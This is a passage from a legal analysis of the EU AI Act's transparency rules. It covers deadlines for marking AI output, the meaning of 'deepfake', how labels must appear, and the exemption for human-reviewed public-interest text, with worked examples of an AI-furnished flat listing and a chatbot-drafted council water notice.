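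Their reading of "or" is not the most natural one, because a guest who is told not to bring food or drink may bring neither. Read that way, the Act requires a mark whenever the meaning changes substantially, and the Commission agrees. But the same reading would also require a mark when only the data changes substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the exemptions for translation and colouring. In practice, the Commission's test is whether the meaning changes substantially, which is close to what Meding and Sorge wanted from an amendment.

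Meding and Sorge's criticism of the deepfake definition is harder to answer with a list of edits. The Act covers content that "resembles" existing persons or things and would falsely appear authentic "to a person". They ask whether a face must match a real individual or only look like one, and whether fooling a child is enough. They also find no clear boundary between "manipulated" content and the processing that every camera does. Still, they think authorities and courts can resolve these points case by case.

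### The extra four months for older systems

The Digital Omnibus gave older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with paragraph 2, under a new Article 111(4) of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* confirms that the amending law is in force and that it postponed no other duty in Article 50. If Anna was already running in July, the bank therefore had to tell customers about the AI from August but could wait until December to mark Anna's replies. A system launched in September had no extra time.

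Paul Weiss adds a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detectors interoperable. The Commission mentions only the December deadline in its passage on the transition, so the February date might not postpone the marking itself. Providers don't have to retroactively mark outputs generated before 2 August.

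## Labelling deepfakes and public-interest text

Few people will run a detector on what they see online, so Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell them directly when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. It also requires a label on AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

Much of the argument about paragraph 4 is about what counts as a "deepfake". The German photographers' association Freelens warns its members that the legal term is far wider than the everyday one, which usually means a fake video of a politician or celebrity. It expects that courts will have to clarify the legal term.

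### The definition in Article 3(60)

A deepfake is an image, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated, so text can't be one. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and be content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Feiler interprets this definition in the two commentaries, which are available only to buyers. Karabegovic (2026), in *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, cites him only on a more general point. Karabegovic describes the Act as complex and at times contradictory, particularly alongside other EU laws, and cites the preface of Feiler and Forgó's German commentary.

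Härting's *A unicorn on a rainbow?*, a law firm's guide, does not count comics or a mermaid in a supermarket as deepfakes, but it does count depictions of real people and places. It is less clear how close the likeness must be. Christiansen points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal required "appreciable" resemblance and that legislators dropped the word from the article, though it remains in recital 134. The European Commission relies on the recital and requires a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing distinctive features. A recital can help explain an article, but it is weak support for restoring a word that legislators removed. Christiansen would set a lower standard, requiring only that the people depicted, or their acquaintances, recognise the likeness.

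### Must the person exist?

The Commission rejects a literal reading of the definition of a deepfake, which would exclude an AI-generated portrait of an invented woman because it resembles no particular existing person. The same reading would exclude a picture of an invented street after an invented bombing. The Commission considers it enough that the subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because such content can also deceive people. Depictions of dragons, or of elephants driving cars, remain outside the definition.

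Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* reported that the May draft already interpreted "existing" broadly, and the Commission kept this approach in July. The German law firm Heuking (2025) had taken a similar view a year earlier, arguing that the test is whether the content as a whole looks like a depiction of reality.

The rule's purpose supports the Commission's reading, since an invented eyewitness can mislead voters as effectively as a fake of a real minister. The wording supports it less. If everything that could exist counts as existing, the word "existing" excludes almost nothing that the test of false appearance wouldn't already exclude. The Commission's test for resemblance also can't be applied to an invented woman, because deployers have to compare the content with the subject it simulates, and she has no original. The German version of the Act slightly helps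 the Commission, because it requires a likeness to "wirkliche" (real) persons and objects, and an invented sofa does resemble real sofas. A court could decide either way, but one reviewing a fine may hesitate to broaden the definition against the company being fined.

### Whose impression decides

The draft already made clear that the deployer's good intentions don't matter, and the final text confirms that the assessment is objective. A company that sends its staff a video of a realistic avatar of its chief executive has made a deepfake, even if it only wanted to congratulate them.

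The obviousness exception for chatbots relies on an average person, but the deepfake definition mentions only "a person". Heuking's 2025 article still applied an average-viewer test, but Heuking (2026) considers how the content appears to people with little technical knowledge. The Commission also rejects the average-viewer test. If the audience foreseeably includes children, elderly people or others with little digital experience, it may be enough that the content would deceive them. This largely answers Meding and Sorge's question of whether fooling a child is enough.

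Christiansen cites Martini for the still stricter view that content may need a label even when most people would easily recognise it as fake. Under the Commission's approach, deployers need to consider only the audience they can reasonably foresee, so they don't have to judge a clip for a corporate newsletter as if it were on television. Content must also be realistic to count as a deepfake, so the Commission excludes a video of mice arguing about cheese, even though a small child might believe in talking mice.

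### What advertisers feared and what the Commission answered

The broad reading affects advertisers most, because an invented human model can need a label just as a celebrity's AI-generated double does. In July 2026, the German agency Die Kavallerie advised businesses in its slides *KI DU BIEST Transparenz* (2026) to assume that any photorealistic image might be a deepfake. Writing about the car industry that month, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) considered it unsettled when an AI-generated picture of a vehicle counts as a deepfake. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, many deployers had waited for the final Guidelines because earlier drafts interpreted "deepfake" so broadly.

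The final text partly addresses this concern. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake, but the Commission says it isn't decisive on its own. The Commission's examples show which advertising counts as a deepfake and which doesn't.

| Content | Deepfake? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A real car against an AI-generated landscape | No | The car itself is shown accurately |
| An AI-generated product image that looks better than the real product | Yes | It can mislead buyers about what they will get |
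| An AI-generated celebrity promoting a product | Yes | Viewers may think the celebrity took part |
| A realistic invented influencer testing a product | Yes | Viewers may think a real person tried it |

Minor edits, such as colour correction or removing a passer-by, usually don't create a deepfake. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* describes a similar rule already in the draft. The Commission is stricter with journalistic images, where substantial changes to the background can mislead readers about an event.

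An AI-generated picture that shows a car accurately in every detail remains a difficult case, because it is truthful about the car but is not a real photograph. The definition covers content that falsely appears authentic *or* truthful, so the picture could need a label for lack of authenticity alone. The Commission's product example, however, covers only images that can mislead buyers about the product, which suggests that an accurate picture needs no label. Taylor Wessing's question is therefore only partly settled.

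### What the label must do

The deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. People must be able to see or hear the label without using a tool or taking any special step, so the provider's machine-readable mark can't replace it.

The Code of Practice deals with placement. WKO, the Austrian Economic Chamber, summarised the second draft of March 2026 for businesses:

| Format | Label in the March draft |
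|---|---|
| Image | Wording such as "AI", "AI-generated" or "Made by AI" |
| Audio | A simple notice in plain language |
| Short video | A label that stays on screen |
| Longer video | A label at the start and at regular intervals |

Companies that signed the Code must follow the final June version, not this draft. Orrick also covers the Commission's proposed "AI-generated" icons.

The difference between short and long videos fits the Commission's approach of assessing "first exposure" separately for each viewer. Someone who joins a livestream halfway through has missed the opening notice, so the deployer should repeat it where possible. On social media, people should see the label when they come across the deepfake while scrolling.

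Deployers often rely on other companies to show their content. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for instance through contracts with distributors. They may use a platform's labelling tool if the label it produces is clear. The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists prominent markings among the measures very large platforms can take against deceptive content, whether or not AI made it.

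### A flat with an AI-furnished living room

Suppose an estate agent photographs an empty living room and uses an AI tool to add a sofa, a rug and a dining table. The picture then appears in an online listing for the flat.

The agent uses the tool professionally and is therefore a deployer. The room exists, so the dispute about invented subjects doesn't affect this case. The duty to label the picture depends on whether the picture falsely appears authentic or truthful.

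Sebastian Schrittwieser discussed such a listing in a television interview. According to the University of Vienna's summary, companies must label photorealistic AI content that they distribute. But the Commission's car example suggests that a picture that shows the room accurately might not need a label, because the flat is the product and the furniture is only its surroundings.

That argument holds only if the AI tool leaves the room itself unchanged. Undersized furniture makes a room look larger, and a bookcase may hide a damp patch. If the tool also enlarges the windows, the picture clearly misrepresents the flat. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard similarly distinguishes routine touch-ups from changes that make a product look better than it is.

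The agent would do best to label the picture in any case, for example with "Furniture added with AI; the flat is sold empty". A label costs nothing and also reduces the risk under consumer law, where Reed Smith warns that a missing AI disclosure could be a misleading omission. The label should be on the picture itself, because buyers may first see it in a list of search results.

The lighter rule for creative works is unlikely to help the agent. Arranging the furniture involves creative choices, but buyers will see the picture as information about a flat.

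### Private deepfakes and criminal investigations

The scope of the exemption for private, non-professional use is disputed. Schrittwieser thinks it ends when content is aimed at a wider public or serves a political purpose, whereas the Commission extends it to some personal deepfakes on social media.

The Commission's more generous reading leaves a large gap. Karabegovic criticises Article 50(4) for not adequately covering private individuals who spread deepfakes on social platforms, one of the main ways people use them. Christiansen adds that people who only share someone else's deepfake aren't deployers, because they haven't used the AI system. Investigators would therefore have to prove who made the deepfake, which is often impossible.

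A label would also do little for many victims. Christiansen cites estimates that 90 to 98% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography, which humiliates the people it depicts even when everyone knows it is fake. The labelling duty only protects viewers from deception, so Christiansen welcomes the EU's plan to ban, from December 2026, AI systems designed to make pornographic deepfakes.

The law-enforcement exception also covers deepfakes. For example, police might have legal authority to use a video of an event that never happened. The same exception applies to public-interest text, such as an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat.

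### Films, satire and games

A lighter duty applies when a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work. The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A notice before a film starts would probably be enough, so the film wouldn't need a caption whenever a deepfaked actor appears.

AI content in a film counts as a deepfake only if it changes something essential to how the audience perceives the film. An AI-generated actor or a digitally rejuvenated star therefore counts, though the lighter duty applies. The Commission exempts an AI-generated prairie behind real actors, because audiences don't expect film scenery to be authentic.

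The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The full duty applies if viewers could be unsure whether they are watching satire or news, or if a work is both creative and informative. Advertisements can qualify for the lighter duty in specific cases, but a teleshopping video in which simulated customers demonstrate a product does not. Realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media don't qualify either. The same scenes in a feature film might, because the audience would know it was watching fiction.

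The Commission's list of artistic deepfakes includes AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style. This stretches the definition of a deepfake, because a style is not a person, object, place, entity or event. The example fits better if the song also imitates the artist's voice. The lighter duty is no defence against claims under copyright or data protection law.

### Text on matters of public interest

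Paragraph 4 requires a label on AI-written text only if the text is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Commission examines each part of this phrase separately.

Text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Text on a company's intranet isn't published, nor is a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A text informs the public only if it aims to communicate knowledge, facts or opinions, which rules out fantasy novels and very short texts with no real content.

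Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety, the environment and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be open to public debate. This covers far more than journalism. A lifestyle article about diets and disease and a listed company's report to investors both qualify. Ordinary product descriptions don't qualify, but those that make claims about health or sustainability may.

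The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control *and* a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a fake photograph needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

Seyfried (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz & Online Werbung*, doubts that the exemption covers text that AI has only manipulated, because the exemption mentions only AI-generated content. Under that reading, oddly, a newspaper could publish an article written entirely by AI without a label once an editor had checked it, but would have to label a journalist's article that AI had partly rewritten. The Commission sensibly applies the exemption to both kinds of text.

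### How thorough the review must be

The Act doesn't say how carefully someone must review the text. The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires someone with the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Checking the grammar, having an editorial policy or letting a second AI system review the text isn't enough.

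This is demanding, but a looser standard would make the exemption almost meaningless, since anyone could avoid the label by glancing at a text before publishing it. A text that is already accurate can pass a proper review unchanged, so Addleshaw Goddard's summary, which refers to text "meaningfully edited by a human", could wrongly suggest that the reviewer has to make changes.

It is less clear how much a reviewer must check in a long document. The Commission accepts review by compliance staff for an AI-generated sustainability report, but doesn't say whether they must verify every figure. A court could reasonably expect closer checks of claims that might endanger someone's health or mislead investors.

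Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission also wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find. But the exemption requires only that someone holds this responsibility, so a missing contact page alone should not make a label necessary.

### A council notice drafted by a chatbot

Suppose a city council finds bacteria in the water supply. An employee asks a chatbot to draft a notice telling residents of three districts to boil their tap water, and the council wants to publish the notice on its website.

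The council, not the employee, is the deployer. The notice is meant for the public and concerns public health, so the council must label it unless the exemption applies.

An official who knows the case compares the draft with the laboratory report, checking the districts, dates and boiling instructions, and has the power to correct the notice or stop it. If the council also takes editorial responsibility, it can publish the notice without a label. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a public official approves AI-generated safety warnings. Just clicking a button to approve the notice isn't enough, however, because the Commission rejects cursory approval elsewhere. The council should keep a short record of who checked what, in case an authority asks.

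If the chatbot shortens the notice for social media or translates it after the official signs off, the new version needs its own review to stay exempt from labelling. Translations are exempt from machine-readable marking, but the Commission's example of an unlabelled translation under paragraph 4 is one that a human has reviewed.

If no qualified official is available at night, the council can publish the warning immediately with an AI label. If it adds a realistic AI-generated picture of a local reservoir, that picture may need its own label, even if an official has checked the text carefully.
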